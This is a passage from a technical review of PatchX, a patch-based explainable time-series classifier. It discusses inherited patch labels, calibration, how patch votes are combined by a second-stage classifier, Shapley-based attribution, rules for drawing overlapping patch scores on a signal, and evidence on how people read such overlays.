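The guarantee depends on negative patterns also occurring in negative bags. Doran and Ray illustrate this with a search for pictures of spoons in which every picture with a spoon also has a fork, and no other picture has a fork, so the labels don't show which of the two matters. If a hospital recorded all its abnormal heartbeats on a machine that adds a short calibration pulse, the pulse would likewise score 1.0. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, give a simpler case in which every bag contains both kinds of instance, so every bag is positive and the labels cannot separate the two.

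Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, proved that without assumptions like these, the unavoidable error is proportional to the average noise rate. In the 50-step example, 7 of every 18 patches have a label that doesn't match their content, a noise rate of 39%. A classifier can still learn the peak, but only because normal series contain many flat patches and no peaks.

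Carbonneau and colleagues tested 16 methods and got results more favourable to inherited labels. On 58 problems built from images, birdsong and newsgroup posts, the two methods that best labelled individual instances were a support vector machine trained on inherited labels and a variant of it. The variant starts from the inherited labels, then relabels the instances and retrains until the labels stop changing. In controlled tests, classifiers trained on inherited labels matched the best specialised methods when more than half of the instances in positive bags were truly positive. That proportion is 22% in the 50-step example and 2% in the 500-step version.

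This seems to conflict with the poor accuracy that Doran and Ray found. The results may differ because Carbonneau and colleagues used measures designed for unbalanced classes, or because the studies used different datasets. Neither study tested neural networks on patches of a signal, though the ten-second birdsong recordings, which were cut into segments, are similar data.

High accuracy on bags is weak evidence that a classifier labels instances correctly. *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) points out that a classifier trained only on bag labels can get a positive bag right by detecting one easy positive instance, after which training does not push it to detect the others.

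The instance labels can also change from one training run to the next. In *Label Stability in Multiple Instance Learning*, Cheplygina, Sørensen and colleagues (2017) trained ten classifiers on lung scans, each on a random 80% of the training data. All ten correctly classified one patient's scan as diseased, but they disagreed about which regions were diseased and consistently classified one visibly damaged region as healthy. These classifiers learned from whole scans first and derived the region labels afterwards. Methods that trained a region classifier directly were generally more stable, which is mildly encouraging for PatchX. It would still be sensible to train a patch classifier several times and check whether the same patches stand out.

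### Memorisation and overconfidence

The ideal scores require the network to give all flat patches the same output. Real noise never repeats exactly, so a network with enough capacity can fit each training patch separately. Each patch occurs once, with one label, so an output of 1.0 for that label minimizes the loss. The training loss can then fall from 0.61 to zero, but the scores no longer show how common a pattern is in each class.

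Suppose such a network gives each new flat patch the label of the most similar patch it has memorised, with full confidence. Seven out of 16 flat patches would then score 1.0 for "anomaly". In a normal series, about four of the nine patches would be wrongly marked as anomalies, and their scores would not distinguish them from a real peak.

Many time-series datasets are small, which makes overfitting more likely. *KDCTime* (2021) found that deep networks overfit easily on the UCR archive, where 120 datasets have fewer than 1,000 training series. Cutting each series into patches produces many more training examples but no new labels. On FordA, with patches of length 20, the 49 patches from each series all share its label.

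Patches from the same series also resemble each other. Carbonneau and colleagues warn that a classifier of molecules may learn to recognise the molecule instead of the property that makes it active. A patch classifier could learn to recognise a particular patient or sensor and associate it with its label. Testing on patches from the training series would hide this problem, so whole series have to be held out.

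Memorisation is one cause of poor calibration. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) defines calibration as the degree to which predicted probabilities match the classifier's accuracy. Checking a patch classifier's calibration requires no new labels. Among held-out patches that score about 0.56 for "normal", about 56% should come from normal series. The ideal classifier passes this test, but the memorising one fails because it is 100% confident about every patch and right about 56% of them.

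The most common summary, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. It would be 0 for the ideal classifier and 0.44 for the memorising one. As *Uncertainty-aware Evaluation of Time-Series Classification for Online Handwriting Recognition with Domain Shift* (2022) notes, the softmax outputs of deep networks are often overconfident or underconfident, and this measure doesn't distinguish the two. Nixon and colleagues found that which correction method looks best depends heavily on the calibration measure used.

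Confident errors do the most damage in an overlay. *Beyond Output-Space Calibration* (2026) measures these as the share of errors with a reliability score above 0.9, in tests on FordA, ElectricDevices and six other datasets. In the 50-step example, that share would be zero for the ideal classifier and 100% for the memorising one. Rescaling the probabilities would not fix the memorising classifier, because it gives false alarms and real peaks the same score.

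Mercier and colleagues report no calibration check for PatchX, so the high confidence in their histograms could reflect patterns unique to a class, overconfidence, or both. On DailyAndSportActivities, class-specific patterns are the more likely explanation because test accuracy for whole series is above 99%.

### Alternatives to copying the label

Labelling every patch by hand would be expensive and would not remove all the label noise. Martinsson, Mogren and colleagues (2025), in *The Accuracy Cost of Weakness*, consider a three-second segment that contains one second of a two-second birdsong. If the annotator marks the song as present, the label is right for one third of the segment. If the annotator marks it as absent, the label is right for the other two thirds. This happens because fixed cuts don't line up with events, so patches with a fixed length and stride have the same problem.

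Another option is to start from inherited labels and discard the pieces that don't fit. Esteban, Zafra and Ventura (2026), in *MIHT*, train a decision tree on all pieces of every series. They then keep the run of consecutive pieces in each series that the tree most strongly associates with the correct class, retrain on those, and repeat. Across 28 datasets, MIHT averaged 59.7% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for the best of 11 other methods.

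That comparison somewhat favours MIHT, because methods that need equal lengths received series truncated to the shortest one. MIHT did very badly on some datasets, including a gesture dataset with 26 classes, where it scored 3.8%, no better than guessing. Esteban and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot validate the stretches MIHT selects without finer labels. The selection could also reinforce an early mistake, since the tree selects its own training data.

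A third approach never labels individual pieces. MILLET and TimeMIL, for example, train through a pooling layer, so the label applies only to the combined output. The drawback is having far fewer labels to learn from. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *Rethinking EEG-Based Disease Diagnosis*, using recordings of brain activity. One dataset has 69,794 short windows from only 88 people.

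They compared inherited labels plus a majority vote with several such methods on their Alzheimer's and depression datasets, using five networks. MILLET did better than the vote in eight of the ten comparisons, usually by one to four percentage points, but did worse by six points in one. TimeMIL did better than the vote in seven, and a method that adds up the windows' contributions did better in only three.

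Their own method, BridgeMIL, first trains the network without diagnoses to represent windows from the same person similarly, then uses the diagnoses to train on whole people. It beat the majority vote in all ten comparisons, by three to nine points. Inherited labels therefore do seem to be a weakness, but avoiding them brought consistent gains only when the network had another way to learn from individual windows. These accuracies are for diagnosing people, so they don't establish whether the windows BridgeMIL weights most heavily are the ones that show the disease.

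## Combining patch predictions into one label

A patch classifier gives the 50-step series nine sets of class probabilities, one per patch, but the user wants a single label. PatchX counts each patch's most probable class as a vote, weighted by its probability. It then adds up the votes for each class, and a conventional classifier, the second stage, predicts the label from the totals.

With $\Phi_c(x_i^p)$ again standing for the probability of class $c$ for patch $p$ of series $i$, the total for class $c$ is

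$$v_{i,c} = \sum_{p\,:\,\arg\max_k \Phi_k(x_i^p)\,=\,c} \Phi_c(x_i^p)$$

The sum includes only the patches whose top class is $c$. The totals for all classes form a vote vector, which has one entry per class however long the series is. Mercier and colleagues pass this vector to a support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest margin between classes, or to a random forest, which combines many decision trees trained on random samples of the data.

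In the running example, an ideally trained network gives a flat patch a probability of 0.5625 for "normal", because that share of flat patches comes from normal series. A normal series has nine flat patches, so its vote vector is (5.06, 0), where the first number is the total for "normal" and the second is the total for "anomaly". An anomalous series has seven flat patches and two that contain the peak, which score 1.0 for "anomaly", so its vector is (3.94, 2.00).

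A majority vote labels both series "normal", by nine votes to none and by seven to two. Comparing the totals doesn't help, since 3.94 is more than 2.00. A trained second stage can instead learn that only anomalous series get any votes for "anomaly", which separates the two.

Adding up the complete probabilities, as Geurts and Wehenkel did, would also work here. Each flat patch then adds 0.4375 to the "anomaly" total, and the anomalous series gets 5.06 for "anomaly" against 3.94 for "normal". This method fails when anomalies are rare. If only 10% of series are anomalous, the same series gets 2.56 for "anomaly" against 6.44 for "normal", while the trained second stage can still use its two votes.

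### Training the second stage

PatchX has a precursor in medical imaging. In *Patch-based Convolutional Neural Network for Whole Slide Tissue Image Classification* (2015), Hou, Samaras and colleagues cut huge tissue scans into patches, summed each class's probabilities over all patches, and trained a support vector machine or logistic regression on the sums. They argued that no single patch should decide a difficult case, that some patches are informative only in combination, and that a trained second stage can correct for bias in the patch network.

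They also held out a tenth of each image's patches from the network's training and trained the second stage on them. Mercier and colleagues describe no such step for PatchX. Holding out patches matters if the network has memorised its training patches, because the training series then give vectors of (9, 0) and (0, 9). A boundary halfway between these would put both (5.06, 0) and (3.94, 2.00) on the "normal" side.

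The bag-of-features classifier of Baydogan, Runger and Tuv has a different safeguard. According to pyts, its second stage learns from out-of-bag probabilities, which come only from trees that did not train on the segment being classified. Neither safeguard holds out whole images or series.

### Voting compared with a trained second stage

Mercier and colleagues tested three ways of getting from patch predictions to a label. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

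| Dataset | Voting | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElectricDevices | 60.68 | 68.56 | 69.29 |
| DailyAndSportActivities | 99.79 | 99.88 | 99.82 |
| CharacterTrajectories | 82.74 | 94.13 | 95.17 |
| FordA | 88.48 | 82.42 | 90.08 |
| Anomaly | 98.23 | 97.25 | 98.41 |

The support vector machine beat voting by 12 points on CharacterTrajectories and by almost 9 on ElectricDevices. Letters share strokes, so many patches of one letter probably vote for another, but the mix of votes can still identify the correct letter even when another letter gets more votes. On the other three datasets, the support vector machine gained less than two points. The random forest did worse than voting by six points on FordA and by one point on the Anomaly dataset.

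Hou and colleagues had similarly mixed results. Logistic regression beat voting on all three of their image tasks, by about 3 to 7 points. The support vector machine beat voting by 4 points on lung cancers and 11 on damaged rails but was 1 point worse on brain tumours.

Voting scored 98.23% on the Anomaly dataset, which is surprising because a majority vote should miss nearly all the anomalies if most patches of an anomalous series look normal, as in the 50-step example. The paper describes the rule only as "majority / occurrence voting". Perhaps "occurrence" means that a single vote for "anomaly" is enough, which would explain the score. The score would also make sense if almost all of the series were normal. The paper doesn't specify whether votes were counted or weighted by probability, or whether the rule was the same for all five datasets. Mercier's (2023) dissertation, *TimeFrame*,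 reprints these results unchanged and uses the same phrase without defining it. We therefore can't tell from the gaps in the table how much a majority vote lowers scores in general.

### Accuracy and running time in 2021

The same experiments compared PatchX with an ordinary convolutional network and with conventional classifiers. Some of the conventional classifiers received the raw series, and others received numerical features calculated from it beforehand. In the table, SVM stands for support vector machine and RF for random forest, and the accuracies are again percentages:

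| Dataset | PatchX, SVM | Convolutional network | SVM, raw | RF, raw | SVM, features | RF, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElectricDevices | 69.29 | 67.31 | 60.69 | 65.21 | 24.23 | 69.46 |
| DailyAndSportActivities | 99.82 | 99.74 | 98.54 | 99.60 | – | – |
| CharacterTrajectories | 95.17 | 96.55 | 98.62 | 98.16 | 92.98 | 98.16 |
| FordA | 90.08 | 88.71 | 83.33 | 74.92 | 92.88 | 100.00 |
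| Anomaly | 98.41 | 98.70 | 97.74 | 96.34 | 99.08 | 99.99 |

Mercier and colleagues describe PatchX as slightly less accurate than the convolutional network, but PatchX with a support vector machine was more accurate on three of the five datasets. No difference exceeds two points, and on FordA the gap is 18 of 1,320 test series. The two seem about equally accurate.

On ElectricDevices, DailyAndSportActivities and CharacterTrajectories, PatchX's figure is the best of the three patch settings the paper tried. If test accuracy guided that choice, the comparison slightly favours PatchX. The convolutional network was also small. Mercier describes four blocks of convolution and pooling followed by a dense layer, trained for at most 50 passes through the data. These 2021 results do not show how PatchX would compare with a stronger network such as InceptionTime.

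The random forest with features had the highest accuracy on ElectricDevices, FordA and the Anomaly dataset. Calculating features for the 45 channels of DailyAndSportActivities took too much time and memory. Mercier and colleagues also object that this approach assumes the useful features are known in advance. Some of the feature results look odd. On ElectricDevices, the same features gave 69.46% with a random forest and 24.23% with a support vector machine, possibly because the features were not scaled, which hurts support vector machines but not trees. The perfect score on FordA, where nothing else in the table reached 93%, is also worth checking for label leakage.

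The training times, in seconds, were:

| Dataset | PatchX | Convolutional network | SVM, raw | SVM, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElectricDevices | 83.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 161.9 |
| DailyAndSportActivities | 220.9 | 32.1 | 511.8 | – |
| CharacterTrajectories | 69.9 | 6.7 | 0.8 | 132.2 |
| FordA | 159.2 | 10.5 | 5.9 | 293.0 |
| Anomaly | 168.5 | 45.3 | 1,290.0 | 3,006.5 |

In the paper's measurements, PatchX took about 4 to 15 times as long to train as the network, and the ratios for labelling the test series were similar. This contradicts the paper's claim that PatchX's computation time is "only slightly higher." Training still took less than four minutes on a single graphics card, and labelling all 1,320 FordA test series took only three seconds.

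The extra time comes from running the network on every patch. Mercier gives the time per series as

$$t = \sum_j \left\lceil \frac{T}{s_j} \right\rceil t_{\text{net}} + t_{\text{head}}$$

where $s_j$ are the strides in use, $t_{\text{net}}$ is the time for one pass through the network and $t_{\text{head}}$ is the time for the second stage. With strides of 5 and 10, a FordA series needs 150 passes instead of one. The measured ratio is much smaller than 150, probably because a graphics card processes many patches at once.

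### What the vote vector leaves out

The vote vector does not record when anything happened. Mercier and colleagues argue that this is harmless because the patch network already accounts for time. This is partly true, since a network that receives unshifted patches can use their position.

But suppose that one class has a bump followed by a dip, the other has a dip followed by a bump, and these events can occur at any time. An early bump or a late dip then suggests the first class, and an early dip or a late bump suggests the second. If both events come late in a series, the bump suggests the second class and the dip suggests the first, regardless of their order. That order would identify the class, but the second stage doesn't have it.

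Mercier and colleagues also tried keeping the patches in order and passing on all of the network's outputs, and report "no information gain" without giving figures. The complete outputs contain at least as much information as a summary of them, so the second stage must have been unable to use the rest on these datasets. It could have had too little training data. With both patch lengths, each CharacterTrajectories series has 63 patches, and each patch gets a score for each of 20 classes. That makes 1,260 numbers per series, compared with 20 in the vote vector, and there are only 1,383 training series.

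This method also ignores every class except the most probable one in each patch. A patch that scores 0.51 for "normal" and 0.49 for "anomaly" adds 0.51 to the "normal" total and nothing to the "anomaly" total. If a tiny change in the patch swaps the two probabilities, the 0.51 goes to "anomaly" instead, which can change the vector of totals substantially.

The vector also doesn't show how many patches produced each total. The anomalous series' (3.94, 2.00) comes from seven weak votes and two certain ones, but six votes of 0.656 and three of 0.667 would give the same result. The bag-of-features classifier would distinguish these cases because it counts how many probabilities fall into each range.

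PatchX also adds votes from short and long patches to the same totals, which may be why it did worse on FordA with both patch lengths than with length 20 alone. Hou and colleagues instead kept a separate set of sums for each patch scale.

How much all this costs is disputed. *Gigapixel Histopathological Image Analysis using Attention-based Neural Networks* (2021) calls it well known that most of the useful information is lost when patches are combined after classification, and favours combining the network's internal features. Hou and colleagues had tried that with a support vector machine. It was two points better than using class probabilities on rails, but one point worse on brain tumours and ten points worse on lung cancers. (Other networks learn the combination rule together with the patch scores, which avoids a separate second stage.)

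### Confident patches and decisive patches

The second stage need not treat a vote for a class as evidence for that class. Suppose that 90% of the series in the 50-step example are anomalous, so that even flat patches vote "anomaly", with a score of 0.875. The vector of a normal series is then (0, 7.88), while that of an anomalous series is (0, 8.13) because two of its votes are worth 1.0. The second stage can still separate the classes by putting the boundary at 8, which correctly labels a normal series "normal" even though all its patches voted "anomaly". However, small errors in the probabilities could easily hide the gap of 0.25 between the two totals.

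Hou and colleagues describe a medical case in which patch predictions for one class can be evidence for another. Oligoastrocytoma is a mixed brain tumour with regions typical of two pure tumour types. Patches from those regions can be classified as the pure types, so the second stage has to learn that the combination indicates the mixed tumour. Their best model correctly classified 40 of 71 oligoastrocytoma scans and labelled 18 as one of the pure types. Pathologists also often disagree about this diagnosis.

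A patch's confidence is therefore not its effect on the label. To find the effect, one has to follow the vote through the second stage. This is simple if the second stage is a linear support vector machine. For the balanced example, the widest-margin boundary between (5.06, 0) and (3.94, 2.00) corresponds to the score

$$g = -0.43\,v_{\text{normal}} + 0.76\,v_{\text{anomaly}} + 1.16$$

which is −1 for the normal series and +1 for the anomalous one. Each flat patch contributes −0.24 and each peak patch +0.76. Replacing one peak patch with a flat one would lower the score from 1 to 0, exactly on the boundary.

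With a curved boundary or a random forest, a vote's effect depends on the other votes. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging over every order in which the votes could arrive. If $g(S)$ is the second stage's output when only the patches in $S$ have cast their real votes and the rest have baseline votes, the effect of patch $p$ among $P$ patches is

$$\phi_p = \frac{1}{P!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[\, g(S_p \cup \{p\}) - g(S_p) \,\right]$$

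where $S_p$ is the set of patches that come before $p$ in a given order. The effects add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. The network doesn't have to run again, because its votes are already known. With nine patches, there are only 512 combinations to put through the second stage. A FordA series has too many combinations to try them all, but a random sample of orders would give an estimate.

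Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, offer a faster approximation for models that feed into other models. Their method first divides the final output among the second model's inputs, then passes each share back to whatever produced that input. Applied to PatchX, with $\psi_c$ as the share of class total $v_c$, $u_{p,c}$ as patch $p$'s vote for class $c$, and a superscript 0 for the baseline, it gives

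$$e_p = \sum_c \psi_c\,\frac{u_{p,c}-u^0_{p,c}}{v_c-v^0_c}$$

where a term counts as zero if its denominator is zero. With the normal series as the baseline, the "normal" total receives a share of 0.48 and the "anomaly" total 1.52. Each peak patch then has an effect of 1.0, and the seven flat patches have none, although each of them voted with a confidence of 0.5625.

The approximation can be wrong when the second stage has sharp thresholds. Suppose a tree outputs "anomaly" when the total of the patches' votes for that label exceeds 0.8, and two patches have votes of 1.0 and 0.6. The first vote is enough by itself and the second is not, so their Shapley values are 1 and 0, against a baseline with no such votes. The approximation gives 0.625 and 0.375. Chen and colleagues accept that their method lacks some of the guarantees of exact methods and recommend it more for debugging than for high-stakes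 decisions.

The explanation also depends on the baseline. In one study, age and sex were prominent in explaining a 74-year-old man's predicted risk of death when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with other older men, his sex had no effect and his physical activity mattered much more. For PatchX, comparing an anomalous recording with normal series would show which patches make it anomalous, while comparing it with other anomalous series would show what is unusual about this one.

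Explaining only the second stage isn't enough either. Chen and colleagues simulated a bank whose model used a fraud score and a credit score from other companies' models. Explaining the bank's model alone showed that the two scores were important, but didn't reveal the payment history behind them. Similarly, explaining PatchX's second stage would show that the "anomaly" total was high, but not which patches were responsible. Mercier and colleagues suggest applying SHAP to the patch network, but this explains why a patch got its probability, not whether its vote affected the label.

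## Drawing overlapping patch scores on the signal

A patch classifier produces one score per patch, but a plot needs one value per time step. Where patches overlap, each step has several scores, and the rule for combining them affects how wide the highlighted stretch looks and sometimes where it appears.

### One value per time step

Let $a_j$ be the score of patch $j$ for one class, and let $J(t)$ be the set of patches that cover step $t$. The usual rules are the sum, the mean and the maximum:

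$$\text{sum}_t=\sum_{j\in J(t)} a_j \qquad \text{mean}_t=\frac{1}{|J(t)|}\sum_{j\in J(t)} a_j \qquad \text{max}_t=\max_{j\in J(t)} a_j$$

Mercier and colleagues don't specify how to combine PatchX scores where patches overlap. Anomaly detectors that score overlapping windows do this in different ways. *Residual-Tail-Informed Flow Matching for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the mean, while *See it, Think it, Sorted* (2024) adds up the confidence scores of all flagged intervals that contain a point. *QVAD* (2026), which looks for anomalies in video, takes the maximum to preserve the strongest evidence. In Python, aeon's *reverse_windowing* function uses the mean by default but also accepts the median or the maximum.

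In the 50-step example, the two patches that contain the peak at step 22 score 1.0 for "anomaly" and the seven flat ones score 0.4375. The rules give:

| Steps | Scores of the covering patches | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 5–14 | 0.44 and 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 15–19 | 0.44 and 1.00 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 20–24 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
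| 25–29 | 1.00 and 0.44 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 30–44 | 0.44 and 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 45–49 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The peak lasts one step, but the mean of the overlapping patch scores is highest across five steps, and the maximum is highest across 15. Every other step scores 0.44, the same as an ordinary flat patch, so a colour scale that starts at zero would make even the ordinary parts of the series look nearly half abnormal.

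With the sum, the two ends look weaker than the other flat stretches only because fewer patches cover them. The sum can also put the highlight in the wrong place. If the peak were at step 2, only the patch covering steps 0 to 9 would contain it. With the same patch scores, the sum would be 1.0 on steps 0 to 4 and 1.44 on steps 5 to 9, so the strongest colour would appear beside the peak. The mean would be 1.0 and 0.72, so the strongest colour would cover the peak.

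The width of the band depends on patch length and stride. If $k$ patches of length $l$ and stride $s$ contain a one-step event, they all share $l-(k-1)s$ steps and together cover $l+(k-1)s$ steps. Here, those counts are 5 and 15. A smaller stride sharpens the peak of the mean score but widens the band of the maximum score. With a stride of 1, ten patches contain the event, and the counts become 1 and 19. The mean then reaches 1.0 only at step 22 and falls by about 0.06 per step on either side.

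This example favours the mean because the network can recognise the peak from any patch that contains it. The maximum works better if the event lasts from step 16 to step 23 and the network recognises it only when it is complete. Only the patch covering steps 15 to 24 then scores 1.0. The maximum marks exactly that patch at full strength, while the mean gives its steps about 0.7 because a flat patch also covers each of them. But with the maximum, one false alarm colours a whole patch at full strength. Taking the maximum for each class separately also means that a step's values no longer add up to one. In the original example, steps 15 to 19 get 1.0 for "anomaly" and 0.56 for "normal".

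Some anomaly detectors use more elaborate rules. *LEAP* (2026) takes a weighted mean in which positions near the edge of a window count less, because the model has less context there. The weight at offset $u$ in a window of length $l$ is

$$\omega_u=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{u-l/2}{0.25\,l}\right)^2\right)$$

In the 50-step example, this turns the flat sections on either side of the mean's peak into slopes. The value rises from 0.50 at step 15 to 0.87 at step 19, stays at 1.0 from step 20 to step 24, then falls from 0.93 at step 25 to 0.57 at step 29. The result looks more precise than it is, because the slopes come entirely from the weights. A patch classifier has only one score for all ten steps, whereas LEAP scores each position in a window separately.

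LEAP then smooths the scores and widens their peaks to tolerate small timing errors. That makes sense for an alarm, which only has to go off near the event, but it blurs an explanation. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* (2025) gives each window's score to its last step, the one that has just arrived, which also suits alarms better than explanations. In the example, this would put the scores of 1.0 on steps 24 and 29, both after the peak.

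### Dividing a contribution by its length

A patch score that is a contribution to the output needs different treatment, because contributions have a total that the drawing should preserve. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, considered SHAP, which gives each segment a share of the model's output. If a segment $S$ of $|S|$ steps has the value $\phi_S$ and every step receives a copy of it, the steps add up to $|S|\,\phi_S$, which is too much. They therefore give each step

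$$\phi_t=\frac{\phi_S}{|S|}$$

so that the steps add up to $\phi_S$ again.

Dividing a segment's score by its length, instead of copying it to every step, can change which stretch looks most important. Suppose a segment of 5 steps contributes 1.0 and a segment of 20 steps contributes 2.0. Copying gives the long segment the stronger colour. Division gives it the weaker one, with 0.1 per step against 0.2 for the short segment. Both pictures are true in a sense, since the long segment contributed more in total but less per step. But a reader sees area as well as colour, so copying makes the long segment look eight times as important (20 × 2.0 against 5 × 1.0) when it contributed twice as much.

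Papadeas and colleagues tested dividing each segment's score by its length, using eight ways of cutting the series, four classifiers and five datasets. They judged the explanations by how the prediction changed when they overwrote the highest-scoring steps. Dividing by length helped in the large majority of cases, most of all on recordings of eye movements and star brightness, where segment lengths were most uneven. With equal segments it made practically no difference, because dividing every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged. A test that overwrites a limited number of steps favours a ranking by contribution per step.

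Their segments don't overlap, but the same principle works for overlapping patches. Each patch's contribution is divided by its length, and each step adds up what it receives:

$$\phi_t=\sum_{j\in J(t)}\frac{\phi_j}{l_j}$$

With the linear second stage worked out earlier for the 50-step example, each peak patch contributed 0.76 to the score and each flat patch −0.24. Steps 20 to 24 therefore get 0.152 each, steps 15 to 19 and 25 to 29 get 0.052, the other steps covered by two patches get −0.048, and the five steps at each end get −0.024. All 50 values add up to −0.16, which is also the total of the nine contributions. (The classifier's constant of 1.16 brings the score to 1.)

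Summed contributions are also weaker at the ends, where only one patch covers each step. The second stage used those steps once and the others twice, so the ends had less influence on the result. Summing is therefore right for contributions, although it is misleading for probabilities.

Dividing a patch's probability by its length doesn't give a meaningful score. If a patch of 10 steps and a patch of 20 steps both score 0.9 for "anomaly", division gives 0.09 and 0.045 per step. These numbers aren't probabilities of anything, and they make the shorter patch look twice as abnormal. The effects of removing patches don't generally have a meaningful total to preserve either. If two abnormal beats are redundant, removing either one alone changes nothing, so their effects add up to zero even though the beats together decide the label. Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, are an exception because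 they are defined to add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline.

Dividing a segment's score equally among its time steps does not show where in the segment the evidence lies. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides the score in proportion to how much hiding each part of the segment affects the output. The steps' scores still add up to the segment's score. In a heartbeat recording, this concentrates the colour on the tip of the main spike. The added detail is only as reliable as the extra measurements made by hiding each part.

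### How PatchX displays its scores

Mercier and colleagues draw a bar over each patch. Its colour shows the predicted class, with blue for normal and orange for anomaly in their examples. Its height and colour intensity both show the confidence, which is the probability of that class. In the 50-step example, the seven flat patches would have blue bars at 56% of full height, and the two peak patches would have orange bars at full height.

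With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so a half-height bar means no evidence, although it looks like moderate evidence. Starting the bars at 0.5 would be clearer.

A filter can restrict the display to one class. Mercier and colleagues use one on FordA, where the anomalies aren't confined to one place. But the views for different classes can overlap. In the 50-step example, the "anomaly" view would mark steps 15 to 29 and the "normal" view would mark steps 0 to 19 and 25 to 49, so ten steps would appear in both. A reader who saw only one view wouldn't know that those steps were also marked for the other class.

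The disagreement between overlapping patches can help locate an anomaly more precisely. In one of their plots, Mercier and colleagues noticed that the anomaly patches included data that also fell in neighbouring patches classified as normal, and concluded that the patches could have been shorter. By the same reasoning, a reader of the 50-step example can rule out steps 15 to 19 and 25 to 29, which places the anomaly in steps 20 to 24. This works for a spike, but it would fail for an event that the network recognises only when a patch contains all of it.

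They also say that using several patch sizes together locates an anomaly more precisely. This is true when the added patches are shorter. With length 20 and stride 10, the two patches containing the peak share steps 20 to 29, and adding the ten-step patches narrows this range to steps 20 to 24. Adding the longer patches to the ten-step ones doesn't narrow the range further, and under the maximum rule it would widen the band from 15 steps to 30.

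The way overlapping patches are drawn can itself act as a projection rule. If the patches are half-transparent strips, one layer has an opacity of 50% and two layers have 75%, so the ends of the series look paler than the rest, as they do with the sum. If the strips are opaque and drawn from left to right, each one hides half of the one before, so the example would show orange on steps 15 to 24. Drawing them from right to left would show orange on steps 20 to 29. Calculating one value per step before drawing avoids both problems.

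In *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*, Schlegel and Keim (2021) review other ways to draw scores on a time series and find drawbacks in most of them. Coloured dots can cover each other, and a line that fades from red to white can disappear where the score is low. Coloured strips behind the signal can overwhelm it. A separate plot for the scores keeps the signal legible but makes it harder to match a score with its place in the signal. They also mention surrounding the line with a tube that thickens and changes colour as the score rises, so the important parts stand out and the rest stays visible.

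Research on charts gives PatchX's design some support. According to *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), hue is a poor way to show ordered quantities, and PatchX uses it for classes, which have no order. *Biased Average Position Estimates in Line and Bar Graphs* (2019) found that people overestimate the average height of bars and underestimate that of lines, although height is widely believed to be the most precise way to show a number. When a chart contains both, people's estimates of each shift towards the other, which could be a problem for bars drawn over a signal.

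Colour may be better than a line for spotting a high-scoring stretch at a glance. *Are Average Estimates in Line Graphs Biased Toward Areas of Higher Variability?* (2026) describes an experiment by Correll and colleagues in which people looked for the month with the highest average in a year of daily data. Participants did significantly better with strips of colour than with a line graph. None of these experiments involved classifier explanations.

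### PatchX's case studies

Mercier and colleagues took a normal series from the Anomaly dataset and gradually raised a peak in it. The true label and PatchX's label for the series both changed to "anomaly" after the third increase. Of the two patches shown, the one covering time steps 10 to 20 changed first. The other contained only part of the peak and changed much more slowly. The researchers conclude that PatchX had learned the class boundary correctly.

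In this case the patch scores respond sensibly to the peak, but one series isn't enough to establish that the boundary is right. The labels in this dataset depend on the mean and standard deviation of the signal, so a peak of the same height can be abnormal in a quiet series and normal in a noisy one. A short patch allows only a rough estimate of either. A better test would be to raise peaks in many series with different amounts of noise and check whether PatchX's threshold moves with the true one.

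In a handwriting case study, PatchX had misclassified an "o" as an "e" and a "w" as a "u". Mercier and colleagues converted the pen movements back into drawings of the letters and coloured each stroke by the class predicted for its patch. This is probably the most readable display in the paper, because anyone can judge whether a stroke looks like part of an "e". It requires a series that traces a shape, so it wouldn't work for a motor's vibration.

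The drawings show which strokes were classified as the wrong letter, but not that those strokes caused the error, since the second stage can treat a stroke classified as one letter as evidence for another. PatchX misclassified about 42 of the 869 test letters, and the paper shows two of them.

The visual comparison with SHAP and LIME also uses two series, one normal and one with a peak. All three methods found the peak. SHAP and LIME coloured only the parts relevant to the prediction, while PatchX gave every patch a class. Mercier and colleagues find PatchX's picture of the normal series more intuitive. This is reasonable, because that series is normal only in that no part of it is abnormal, and a row of blue patches shows this well.

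However, SHAP and LIME explained the ordinary convolutional network, not PatchX, so the pictures differ in both model and method. SHAP also showed which channel mattered, which PatchX can't do because its patches include all channels. Only the researchers judged which picture was more intuitive.

A few pictures can reveal what a display looks like and expose an obvious fault, such as when PatchX's network used a peak outside its patch, but they can't show how often the display is right, especially when the researchers choose the examples. Esteban and colleagues picked theirs at random, one for each of six hand gestures. In most of them, the highlighted stretch had a distinctive shape near the middle of the series, but that doesn't prove the display highlighted the right stretch.

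### Whether people read overlays correctly

There seem to be no studies of whether people read patch overlays correctly. The closest evidence is from *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 200 people on heatmaps drawn over time series. Each series had 200 steps and consisted of random ups and downs plus a 30-step peak or valley that determined its class. The heatmap showed where this feature was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted a simulated classifier's label for 20 new series.

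For some groups, the researchers shifted the highlight sideways so that it only partly overlapped the feature. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Overlap with the feature | Average accuracy | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

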